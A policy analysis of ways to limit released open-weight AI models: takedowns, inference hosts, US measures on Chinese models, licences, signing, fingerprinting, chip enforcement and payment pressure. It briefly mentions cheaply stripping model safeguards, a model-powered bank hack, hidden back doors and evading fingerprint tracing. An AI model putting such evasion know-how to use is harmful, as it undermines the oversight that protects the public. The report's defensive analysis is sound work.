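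Cloudflare, which had protected Kiwi Farms from attacks that flood a site with traffic, stopped serving the forum on 3 September. Its Russian replacement, DDoS-Guard, dropped it two days later, and another firm did so on 15 September. In October several of the internet's largest network operators began refusing the forum's traffic. Kiwi Farms was completely offline from 19 to 26 September and again from 23 to 29 October, but its operator kept finding other providers and eventually hosted it through his own company.

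The researchers had a full copy of the forum's 10.1 million public posts and commercial estimates of its web traffic. They compared daily figures before and after 3 September, using data from July to December. Posts, active users and visits all fell by about half. A randomly chosen day before 3 September had more posts than a randomly chosen day after it about 19 times in 20. Posting on a rival forum did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that something else caused the drop.

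Vu and colleagues also report that 87 per cent of casual users left, while about half of the core members, who had written most of the posts, stayed. These percentages are less informative than the fall in daily activity, because the researchers counted everyone who had posted since 2013 and treated anyone who did not post after the disruption as having left. Some of those people had probably lost interest years earlier.

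Combined action against Kiwi Farms in 2022 achieved more than earlier withdrawals by individual companies. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal had banned the forum in 2016, and hundreds of hosting providers had banned it over several years, without reducing its overall activity. But the pressure in 2022 was brief. Campaigners posted nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day and almost none a few weeks later. The publicity also briefly raised search interest in the forum sevenfold, and 1,488 apparent newcomers joined after the disruption.

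Police action has had similar limits. When the FBI closed the drug market Silk Road, trade moved to several smaller markets. Vu and colleagues write that the FBI's action against services that attack websites for a fee cut attacks significantly, but that the market recovered quickly. They doubt that court orders against individual service providers would be very effective against a scattered community unless the authorities can also arrest or otherwise deter the people who maintain its site.

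### Fewer users, but not necessarily less danger

Some of this should carry over to model weights. Many casual users will probably give up if hubs and file hosts all remove a model and keep removing new copies, but most people will go elsewhere if only one of them does so. A publicised removal may also attract people who would otherwise never have heard of the model.

Weights are harder to suppress than a forum, though, because they need less upkeep. The operator of Kiwi Farms had to keep its servers running, protect them from attack and tell members where to find the site each time it moved. A person who has downloaded a model can run it offline without further help from the uploader. The model also works equally well if everyone else deletes their copies, whereas people have less reason to visit a forum as its members leave.

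Blocking a piracy site can be worthwhile even if many people get around it, because a film studio gains whenever a viewer finds piracy too troublesome and buys the film instead. Small reductions in use also help with sexual deepfakes made with open models, because the number of victims depends heavily on how many people use the tools. Halving the number of users could prevent a great deal of harm.

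Total downloads matter much less for an attack that a single skilled group could carry out. If ten such groups want a removed model and each independently has a one-in-two chance of giving up, removal would halve the number that get it, on average. But the chance that all ten give up is only 1 in 1,024, so at least one would almost certainly get the model. Groups with money and expertise would probably be more persistent than this example assumes.

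Size and age may reduce circulation somewhat. A torrent can no longer supply the whole file once the people sharing it no longer have every piece between them, and few people will keep a terabyte-sized model once better ones are available. Removing a model early could therefore reduce the number of people who ever get it. But a group that saved a copy can still use it years later, with no loss of capability.

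## Can hosting companies limit who runs a released model?

A saved copy of a large model is of little use without a computer powerful enough to run it, and few people own one. Many therefore pay an inference host for the tokens a model reads and writes. The host knows which model it is running and which customer is paying, and it can keep logs, filter requests and close accounts. But these controls don't affect people who run the model themselves.

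### Why large models favour hosts

A model with 750 billion weights needs about 375 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, and one with 3 trillion needs about 1.5 terabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the smaller model, but the larger one needs three such servers working together.

The table applies this arithmetic to four models released between July and November 2026. The largest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was also the largest open-weight model to date when it was released, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). The chip counts are minimums, because a server also needs memory for the text it is processing.

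| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | 750 billion | 1.5 TB | 375 GB | 5 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 408 GB | 6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 TB | 525 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 18 |

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its weights for each token, which keeps computation low. But menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* warns that the model is still not a small application that any computer can run. All the weights have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Someone who runs the model alone pays for a lot of memory that is idle most of the time, while a host can share the same memory among many customers.

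At $3 per chip-hour, renting three eight-chip servers to run Kimi K3 costs $72 an hour, or about $52,000 for a month of continuous use. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, according to The Indian Express. Ignoring the smaller charge for input, a customer would have to generate about 3.5 billion tokens a month before renting the servers became cheaper. Few individuals or small companies generate close to that many.

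### Running a model without a host

Quantisation weakens the memory constraint, and developers sometimes do it for users. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral published a compressed version of Large 4 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips alongside the ordinary weights. Going below 4 bits saves more memory but usually makes a model noticeably worse.

Desktop computers are also becoming powerful enough to run these models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes running the model on Apple's Mac Studio. Two of these machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each are enough, according to Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), and Apple got more than 36 tokens per second from four. That is about 3 million tokens a day, which is far too few for a company with thousands of customers but could be plenty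 for one programmer or a small group looking for flaws in other people's software.

The licence for Muse Spark Open also lets developers distil it into smaller models. If a host refused to run the original, others could still use some of its capabilities by running these smaller models on cheaper hardware.

A user can also rent chips and install the model on them. Renting three servers, enough to run Kimi K3, would cost $720 for ten hours. The compute provider would see only a rental of 24 chips, far below the limit in BIS's rule on remote access, and would not normally read the prompts.

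Skilled attackers may find these costs trivial. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public accounts of an attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn, using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A commercial host might have noticed the attack and closed the account, but no host could have done so if the attacker ran the model on private servers.

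### The market for hosted models

Many companies can offer the same released model. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, Letem světem Applem listed the specialist hosts Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius and Together AI among the services offering access. The large cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered the weights. Customers could also reach the model through OpenRouter, which routes each request to a host.

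Much of the public evidence about this market comes from OpenRouter. In August 2026, its American users sent 60 per cent of their tokens to open-weight models, most of which were Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenRouter's three most-used models in October were all Chinese (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Hindustan Times).

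These shares cover only OpenRouter's traffic, not the whole market. The House committees warn that router data could drastically understate the use of Chinese models, because it omits companies that run a model on their own servers. But the data could also overstate their use, because OpenRouter probably attracts people who like to switch between models, while a company that buys all its AI directly from OpenAI or Anthropic has no need for a router. The figures also do not show how much of the hosting any one company does.

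A single host can achieve only so much by refusing to serve a model, because its customers can easily switch to another host. Many hosts offer the same weights through similar interfaces, so a customer may only need to change a web address and an API key, and a routing service can do this automatically. If Together AI dropped a model, its customers could move to Fireworks the same day. To be effective, a refusal would have to involve most hosts at once, much as the campaign against Kiwi Farms involved several kinds of internet company.

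Hosts currently do little in public to vet the open models they carry, though they may do more privately. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* finds only one case in which a major provider publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, when Microsoft announced that it would host DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now tells customers in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, and leaves them to assess the safety of those models. But a large cloud company already has the staff and chips to test the few dozen models that account for most use, which is much easier than testing the millions of uploads on a hub.

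### Making hosts vouch for Chinese models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed it within one generation of the American frontier. The evidence that it was especially dangerous was weaker. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that a joint British and American government evaluation found K3's cyber capabilities to be significantly below those of other frontier models.

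Between the announcement and the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that the administration had considered in 2025, based on unnamed sources:

- An executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department would have added several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American companies cannot export without a licence.
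- Commerce would have used its powers over domestic supply chains to target Chinese open models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office would have issued a warning about Chinese laboratories.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation had stopped all four. Some of those officials had since left, and K3's success gave supporters of a ban a new argument. By early September, Sharma writes, the administration was reportedly again considering Entity List designations and the hosting order.

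The hosting order would probably have worked as a ban for many companies. Nobody can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights contains no hidden flaw, so a careful cloud company would drop Chinese models to avoid unlimited liability. A small host with few assets might keep offering them, because it could go bankrupt instead of paying. The order could therefore have moved customers from the companies best able to monitor them to these small hosts.

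The order would also have addressed a different danger. As Axios describes it, a host would have been liable if the security of a Chinese model failed, for example because the model wrote insecure code or contained a back door. Those are risks to the host's customers, whereas a release limit is mainly meant to protect other people from those customers. A model could pass every test for back doors and still be extremely good at attacking networks. The order would also have depended on nationality, as the chip rules do, so an equally capable American model would have faced no such requirement.

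### What Washington adopted

By late November 2026 the administration had not adopted the hosting order. In August the White House agreed a voluntary framework for testing AI models before release, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it explicitly does not restrict open models that are already public. Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that a ban on Chinese open models was still under consideration later that month. In November, Reuters wrote that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies and were discussing a milder plan that would require American companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites. The warning may be the exception, since the House report draws on a joint advisory that the NSA and two other agencies issued in September.

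Moonshot had not been added to the Entity List either, although many people expected it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he was considering blacklisting the company, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. By mid-October, it had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The seven companies that Commerce listed in November were in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Commerce cited a risk that they would divert chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). One is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies any diversion (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

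Diplomacy may have been one reason for the delay. According to people quoted in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List might not have kept its models off American servers. The list restricts what American companies supply to a listed company, whereas a host that downloads weights is receiving something. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, but its newer models are still available to Americans, and Just Security reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated them. A listing can still make a cautious host avoid a developer, particularly if the two would need a contract or have to exchange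 technical information.

According to Sharma, all the restrictions Congress has enacted work through the government's own purchases. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has also excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The House committees want to extend such bans to other Chinese models, government contractors and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

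Procurement bans leave gaps if they name only one company. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Procurement bans can protect government systems and reduce a developer's sales, but they do not stop a private host from serving the same model to everyone else.

### Licences that single out hosts

Some developers already restrict hosts, through the licences attached to their weights:

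- Kimi K3: a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in total annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially, according to Just Security.
- Muse Spark Open: a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before it offers access as a service. This is the account in Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.
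- Mistral Large 4: companies can use, modify and sell products built on the model, but those that sell access to the model itself need a commercial agreement with Mistral, menow.fr reports.

DeepSeek's models, by contrast, come with permissive licences that let any host sell access without a revenue limit.

These clauses require large hosts to negotiate, and presumably to pay, regardless of what the model can do or what the host's customers want it for. A respectable cloud company needs a separate agreement with Meta to host Muse Spark Open, but a criminal group running it on its own machines does not. The clauses have a commercial purpose, since Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral all sell access to their own models and a host that downloads the weights for free can undercut them.

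The clauses could still be useful to a regulator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn far more than $20 million, so each would need an agreement with Meta before offering Muse Spark Open as a service. A government could require Meta to include safety terms in that agreement, such as identity checks on customers who want a version without safeguards. But this would depend on the developer's cooperation. Moonshot could waive its clause for any host, and a thief who posts stolen weights has no right to license them.

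A developer would also have to enforce its licence against hosts that ignored it. That is realistic against a known company with assets, but much harder against a small host that changes its name or one in a country whose courts would not help. Meta's licence for the original LLaMA did not stop people from copying the model.

### What a refusal achieves

If the main American hosts all refused a model, many people would probably stop using it. Running it themselves would cost more or take skills they lack, and most customers only want a model that is good and cheap. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, so it might well choose a different model if those providers dropped Qwen. Like takedowns, refusals by hosts would help most against harms that grow with the number of users.

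Some customers would use foreign services instead. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud unit said its servers, which use its own chips, could run Kimi K3, and that a platform based on Huawei's chips had also adapted to it. Moonshot also sells access directly. A refusal meant to improve security could worsen it for American companies that moved to one of these services, because they would send their data to China, which they can avoid today by using an American host.

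Limits on hosting would also make released models harder for some defenders to use. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that Hugging Face used a local copy of GLM-5.2 to analyse a cyberattack after American models blocked its requests. Hugging Face had the hardware for this, but a hospital or a small security company might need a host. Hosts could reduce this problem by checking who their customers are and keeping access open for those with a good reason, though they would have to collect more information about all their customers.

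The effect of a refusal on the releaser's income is harder to predict. Moonshot would lose any fees from American hosts, but it could gain customers who switch to its own service. Sharma notes that Moonshot's revenue from selling access has reportedly tripled since it released K3, while the weights were free to download. If the hosts' customers moved to closed American models instead, Moonshot would lose the fees without gaining the customers.

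Hosts could affect future releases mainly through this possible loss of foreign customers. A laboratory that publishes weights to win those customers has less reason to do so if no foreign host will carry them, and it may agree to withhold a dangerous model to keep its other models on the market. The threat is weaker against a laboratory that mainly wants to serve Chinese customers or has a government willing to cover its losses, and it does not deter a thief who never expected to earn money from the weights.

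## Can weights be identified reliably enough to enforce a rule?

Hubs and hosts can refuse a forbidden model only if they can recognise it. An unaltered copy is easy to recognise, but users fine-tune, quantise and convert the models they share, and each of these changes the file. Cryptographic signatures identify exact files and their issuers. Fingerprints, which are statistical traces in a model's weights or outputs, can link a changed copy to its source, though they sometimes identify the wrong model.

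### How a developer signs a model

Signing starts with a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 method. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same number, but changing one weight out of 750 billion gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files.

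A hash does not show who issued a file, so the developer adds a digital signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works like this:

1. The developer's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights and the settings.
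2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. A user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key.

One signature covers the whole manifest, so nobody can combine signed files from different versions and pass them off as one release. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that deleting one settings file from a small IBM model makes verification fail, even though the weights have not changed.

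The user also needs to know whose key it is. A company can publish its own key or get a certificate from an authority that vouches for it. A third option is Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that spares developers from guarding a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, where a company can look for models that an insider has signed in its name.

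A successful check shows that someone with access to a particular account signed these exact files. The user has to know which account to expect, so IBM gives the email address that should appear on signatures for its Granite models. Having an account is weaker evidence of identity than passing a bank's identity checks. A thief could open a new account and use it to produce a valid signature for stolen weights. Google (2025) adds that signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the systems that trained the model.

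A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, that the signer trained it or that anyone gave permission to publish it. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 has a "Signed" badge in Nvidia's model catalogue, but users verify the signature with Nvidia's certificate, so it shows that Nvidia issued that copy, not Meta. A regulator could show permission by adding its own signature to the manifest of each model it approves, and a hub would then check for both signatures.

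### Who signs models today

Adoption of model signing is patchy. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, making it the first major hub to offer signing. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Google's hub, Kaggle, tried a system that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls this an experiment and a prototype, but also lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the standard. Sigstore's announcement mentioned Hugging Face, the most important hub for a release limit, only as a place where developers could add signing.

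Ordinary software gives some idea of how widely developers adopt voluntary signing. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.9 billion commits (recorded changes to code) and found signatures on 17.6 per cent. Only 0.02 per cent of the signed commits used the type of signature that includes Sigstore's. According to the study, people who sign are unusually security-conscious. If the same is true of model developers, voluntary signing will mostly identify people who were unlikely to break a release limit.

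### Blocking listed files or admitting approved signers

A hub could keep a blocklist of the hashes of forbidden files, and it would almost never block an innocent file by mistake. A laboratory could also give hubs the hashes of its unreleased weights, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. If a thief then uploaded those weights unaltered, every participating hub could refuse them immediately.

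But any change to the file defeats a blocklist, even a change not meant as evasion, such as quantising a model to fit on a home computer. Listing the hashes of likely quantised copies in advance is difficult because the hub would have to recreate each file exactly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running quantised models locally, and found that none recorded enough about how its publisher had built the file for someone else to do this.

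Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four of these repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. They then added a setting for how the software rounds its arithmetic and, for some models, the precise recipe for each part of the network. With these missing details, they exactly matched seven of eight files on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. So two people can quantise the same weights in good faith and get different hashes, and a blocklist would need an entry for every likely combination of settings.

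Under an allowlist, the hub accepts only models from approved signers. It doesn't need to recognise a disguised copy or an unfamiliar model, because it refuses any model without an approved signature. But it also refuses lawful work by anyone who hasn't been through the approval process, which today means most people who upload models.

If the list covers approved developers, any of them can sign a model that exceeds the limit, but if it covers individual models, somebody has to approve every fine-tuned version. Liu and Tsai's work suggests that quantised copies could be approved automatically if publishers recorded their quantisation settings. A hub could then recompute the copy from the approved weights and accept it when the hashes matched. To check a fine-tuned model this way, the hub would have to repeat the training and get exactly the same result.

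### Tracing a modified copy to its source

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. One way to measure the resemblance is to treat the two sets of weights as long lists, *a* and *b*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* ÷ (√Σ*aᵢ²* × √Σ*bᵢ²*)

Identical lists score 1. Lists from models that different developers trained separately score close to 0, because the positive and negative products cancel out. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Comparing file hashes would not have linked the copy to the original.

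Their tool combines this measure with three others and reads only a sample of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. Hugging Face gains roughly 2,400 models a day, so checking them all at that speed would take 80 hours of computer time daily, which four ordinary machines running full-time could handle. Larger models would take longer, but the checks would still need far less computing than testing what each model can do.

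A regulator that suspects an inference host of serving a restricted model may be able to see only the model's answers, not its weights. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, developed a test for this situation. It uses multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong in an unusual way, confidently choosing the same wrong option even when the options are reordered. A model that shares many of these mistakes probably has the same origin. In one illustration with 40 selected questions, a fine-tuned relative of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the source's answer to 39, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

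*Witness Overlap* (2026) reran a test by Nikolic and colleagues that checks whether two models choose the same next token more often than independently trained models do. The table compares the three experiments.

| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect | Derived models found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | The weight file | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
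| Nikolic and colleagues, rerun in *Witness Overlap* | Answers | 146 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 87.8% of the related pairs among 770 | 1%, set as the threshold |

The perfect score in the first row comes from only 107 attempts, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Bin Adil and Aamir also left two difficult models out of the score. The tool found no match for one, whose developer had added layers, and could not fully read the other, which was quantised in a format it did not support.

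How reliably a modified model can be identified depends on the modification and on the test. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the cosine measure fell noticeably for some heavily fine-tuned models and fell almost to zero after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. The paper's own method gave scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested.

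A developer can also embed a fingerprint by training the model to respond in a distinctive way to certain questions. In experiments reported in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), one such fingerprint still appeared in 87 to 99 per cent of the relevant answers after further fine-tuning on four datasets, and questions on other subjects never triggered it. The method helps only if the developer embedded the fingerprint before the weights got out.

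All of these tests work much better when nobody is trying to evade them. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to hide its origin. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust, and they do not claim to catch someone who can afford substantial retraining. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights, because the new model does not inherit the original ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) includes tracing models among the unsolved problems.

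Even with better methods, fingerprints would show only where a model came from, not what it can do. A model trained from scratch matches nothing on record, however dangerous it is. If someone fine-tunes a permitted model until it exceeds the limit, the test will correctly link it to the permitted original but will not show that it has become more capable. Fingerprints are therefore most useful for identifying copies of a model that a regulator has already restricted, such as a stolen model.

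### How many innocent models a test would flag

Even a highly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when restricted models are rare. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's analysis of activity up to August 2026 covered 2.96 million public models. If a hub compared about 3 million models with one restricted model, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

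Suppose that 500 of the 3 million models derive from the restricted model, and that the test finds 90 per cent of them, or 450. The 500 and the 90 per cent are both invented. The table shows how likely a flagged model is to be a real match at different error rates.

| False-positive rate | Innocent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are real matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1.5% |
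| 0.1% | 3,000 | 13% |
| 0.04% | 1,250 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 30 | 94% |

The first row corresponds to the threshold that Zhang and colleagues used, and the third to the single error in *Witness Overlap*. But one error in 2,400 pairs is too few to measure the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.23 per cent, which would mean about 30 to 7,000 false alarms. Comparing each upload with 20 restricted models instead of one could multiply that number by up to 20.

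Whether a 0.1 per cent error rate is tolerable depends on what the hub does with flagged models. Removing them automatically would be hard to defend, since seven out of eight removals would be mistakes. Using flags only to decide which models to examine more closely is much more reasonable. Once the hub had checked its existing collection, 2,400 uploads a day would produce only two or three false alarms for each restricted model, which a small team could review. A hub could then use fingerprints to choose cheaply which uploads to put through expensive capability tests, at least among derivatives of known models.

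A second, different test would also help. If it had the same 0.1 per cent error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only three of the 3,000 wrongly flagged models would fail both. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because two laboratories that train on similar data can produce models that appear related on several tests.

A regulator needs stronger evidence to punish someone than a hub needs to investigate further. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the number for days, until someone showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set their own tool to risk missing matches rather than making false accusations, and it reports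 only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing tests don't guarantee a limit on false accusations, and proposes one that works to a confidence level chosen in advance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests, but they require the original developer's training data and are somewhat costly to run. A developer whose weights were stolen could run these tests itself, but if it refused to show outsiders the data, a court would have to decide how much to trust the result.

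### What a registry would add

A hub can use signatures and fingerprints only if it has something to compare them with. A public registry could list each approved model's hashes, its fingerprint, its developer's verified identity, the model it derives from and the regulator's decision. A confidential section could hold fingerprints of unreleased models. A fingerprint in Bin Adil and Aamir's system is about 1.5 megabytes, so a laboratory could help hubs recognise stolen weights without sharing the weights themselves.

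Parts of this already exist as draft standards. Liu and Tsai describe a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, for recording the hashes of a model's source weights, its quantised version and the conversion tool. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, sets out three levels of model signing. The first is a basic signature, the second links a model's signature to those of the models it builds on, and the third adds structured statements that software can check against a policy. A regulator's approval could be one of those statements.

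These schemes mostly depend on people declaring where their models come from. More than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Most of these omissions are probably innocent, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also leave the field blank. A registry could require a declaration and use fingerprints to look for false ones. It would still help only where somebody checks it, and someone who downloads a model by torrent and runs it at home has no reason to check.

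### Weights and chips that demand permission

In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose weights that anyone can download but that work well only if the owner authorises each request. They explain that a simple check at the start of the program would not work, because anyone with the files could find and remove it. The check would have to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it was as hard as training the model again.

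Cheng and colleagues prove that perfect protection is impossible against an opponent who has unlimited computing power and can learn from unlimited authorised answers. Their working version relies on fingerprints and financial penalties, so it catches unauthorised use afterwards instead of preventing it. The scheme would also need the developer's cooperation, and a developer determined to publish usable weights would not cooperate.

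The other possibility is to put the check in the chip, which would hash the weights as they loaded and refuse to run them without an approved signature. A milder version, called attestation, would let the chip run any weights but produce a signed statement of what it had run. Attestation would help an inspector but would not stop the user from running unapproved weights.

Most hardware on sale today does not check whether the weights it runs are forbidden. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential computing mode, which can keep encrypted weights hidden from the owner of the machine. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes it as a form of digital rights management for AI models. The mode lets a developer control where its own model runs, and could make theft harder, but the same chip will run anybody else's unencrypted weights. The company Taalas makes chips with one model built permanently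 into the circuits. A chip built with a permitted model cannot run a forbidden one, but anyone who wanted to run a forbidden model would use other hardware.

Research prototypes cover parts of the problem on a small scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes two, TALOS and Keyfort, that run programs in a protected part of a processor and prevent unauthorised copying. Keyfort's developers reported moving a protected program to another machine in 0.7 seconds, but only for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data. At 4 bits per weight, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is about 23 million times larger than that limit. Another design, *Tessera* (2026), would decrypt weights at nearly full speed on chips for small devices. No shipping product uses it, and it can't yet detect tampering with the weights in memory.

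The more ambitious schemes are proposals:

- FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces rules. Gomes writes that the rules could be updated, and that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could have the power to set them.
- A secure weight module, described in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), would store a model and run it inside one sealed device, so that even a well-funded attacker could not extract the weights.
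- *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a signed licence that names a model, an amount of computing and an expiry date. The chip could check it without a network connection.
- *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) suggests tying licensed weights to a single device so that they would not work on another.

The licence comes closest to a chip that runs only approved weights, because it specifies the model. The secure module and the device-bound weights help a developer that wants to keep control of its weights, but they have no effect on weights that a developer publishes as an ordinary file.

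Gomes opposes broad restrictions on open weights and suggests starting with three hardware rules instead: chips would log large training runs, the most capable models would run only as registered instances, and chips would check in periodically or lose some of their abilities. He says these rules would not restrict what people build or how they deploy it. The second rule is hard to reconcile with that claim, since people could not freely download and use a model that runs only as a registered instance.

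A chip that enforced an approved list would face the same problem as a hub, because every fine-tuned or quantised version has a new hash. It would also have difficulty with training, which changes the weights at every step. Exempting chips used for training would leave a large gap, since those chips can also run finished models. AI chips also do scientific calculations built from the same basic operations, so the chip would need a way to tell whether the numbers it was multiplying belonged to a language model.

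Older chips would be outside the scheme for years, as they would with location checks. Gomes accepts this and argues that governing new hardware is enough, because the uncontrolled share of chips shrinks as new ones spread. But whether someone can run a model that is already public depends much less on that share than on whether some old chips still work. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

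## Can payment processors and app stores limit applications built on open models?

Signatures and chip rules would not stop someone who owns a few old H100s from running a public model. But most users of open models reach them through a website or phone app that somebody else built, and the builder usually wants to take card payments or appear in an app store. So payment companies and app stores can make a product built on a released model much harder to sell or find, even though they never handle the weights.

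### How a card company's rule reaches a website

When a customer pays by card, the merchant's website sends the payment to a processor such as Stripe, which works with a bank that belongs to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. Contracts require the bank, the processor and the merchant to follow the network's rules. Mastercard, for example, forbids merchants to submit transactions that are illegal or that, in its sole discretion, may damage its goodwill. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which will usually try to recover the money from the merchant. The bank may also add the merchant, for five years, to a shared list that other banks check before they accept new merchants.

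A threat to withdraw works quickly because the payment company doesn't have to prove anything in court. It can end the contract at short notice, giving up one customer but cutting off most of the website's income. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub within a week of a New York Times column about videos of abuse on the site. Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders that month.

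Apple and Google have similar power over apps. They review an app before listing it and can remove it later if it breaks rules its developer accepted. In most countries, iPhone owners have no other ordinary way to install apps, though Android owners can get them elsewhere. The stores take a share of many sales, so enforcing the rules can cost them money.

### Payment pressure on Civitai

The closest real test of payment pressure on a model hub is the case of Civitai, which hosts image models and sells a currency called Buzz for generating images. According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. This is the company's own account, and it does not name the processors.

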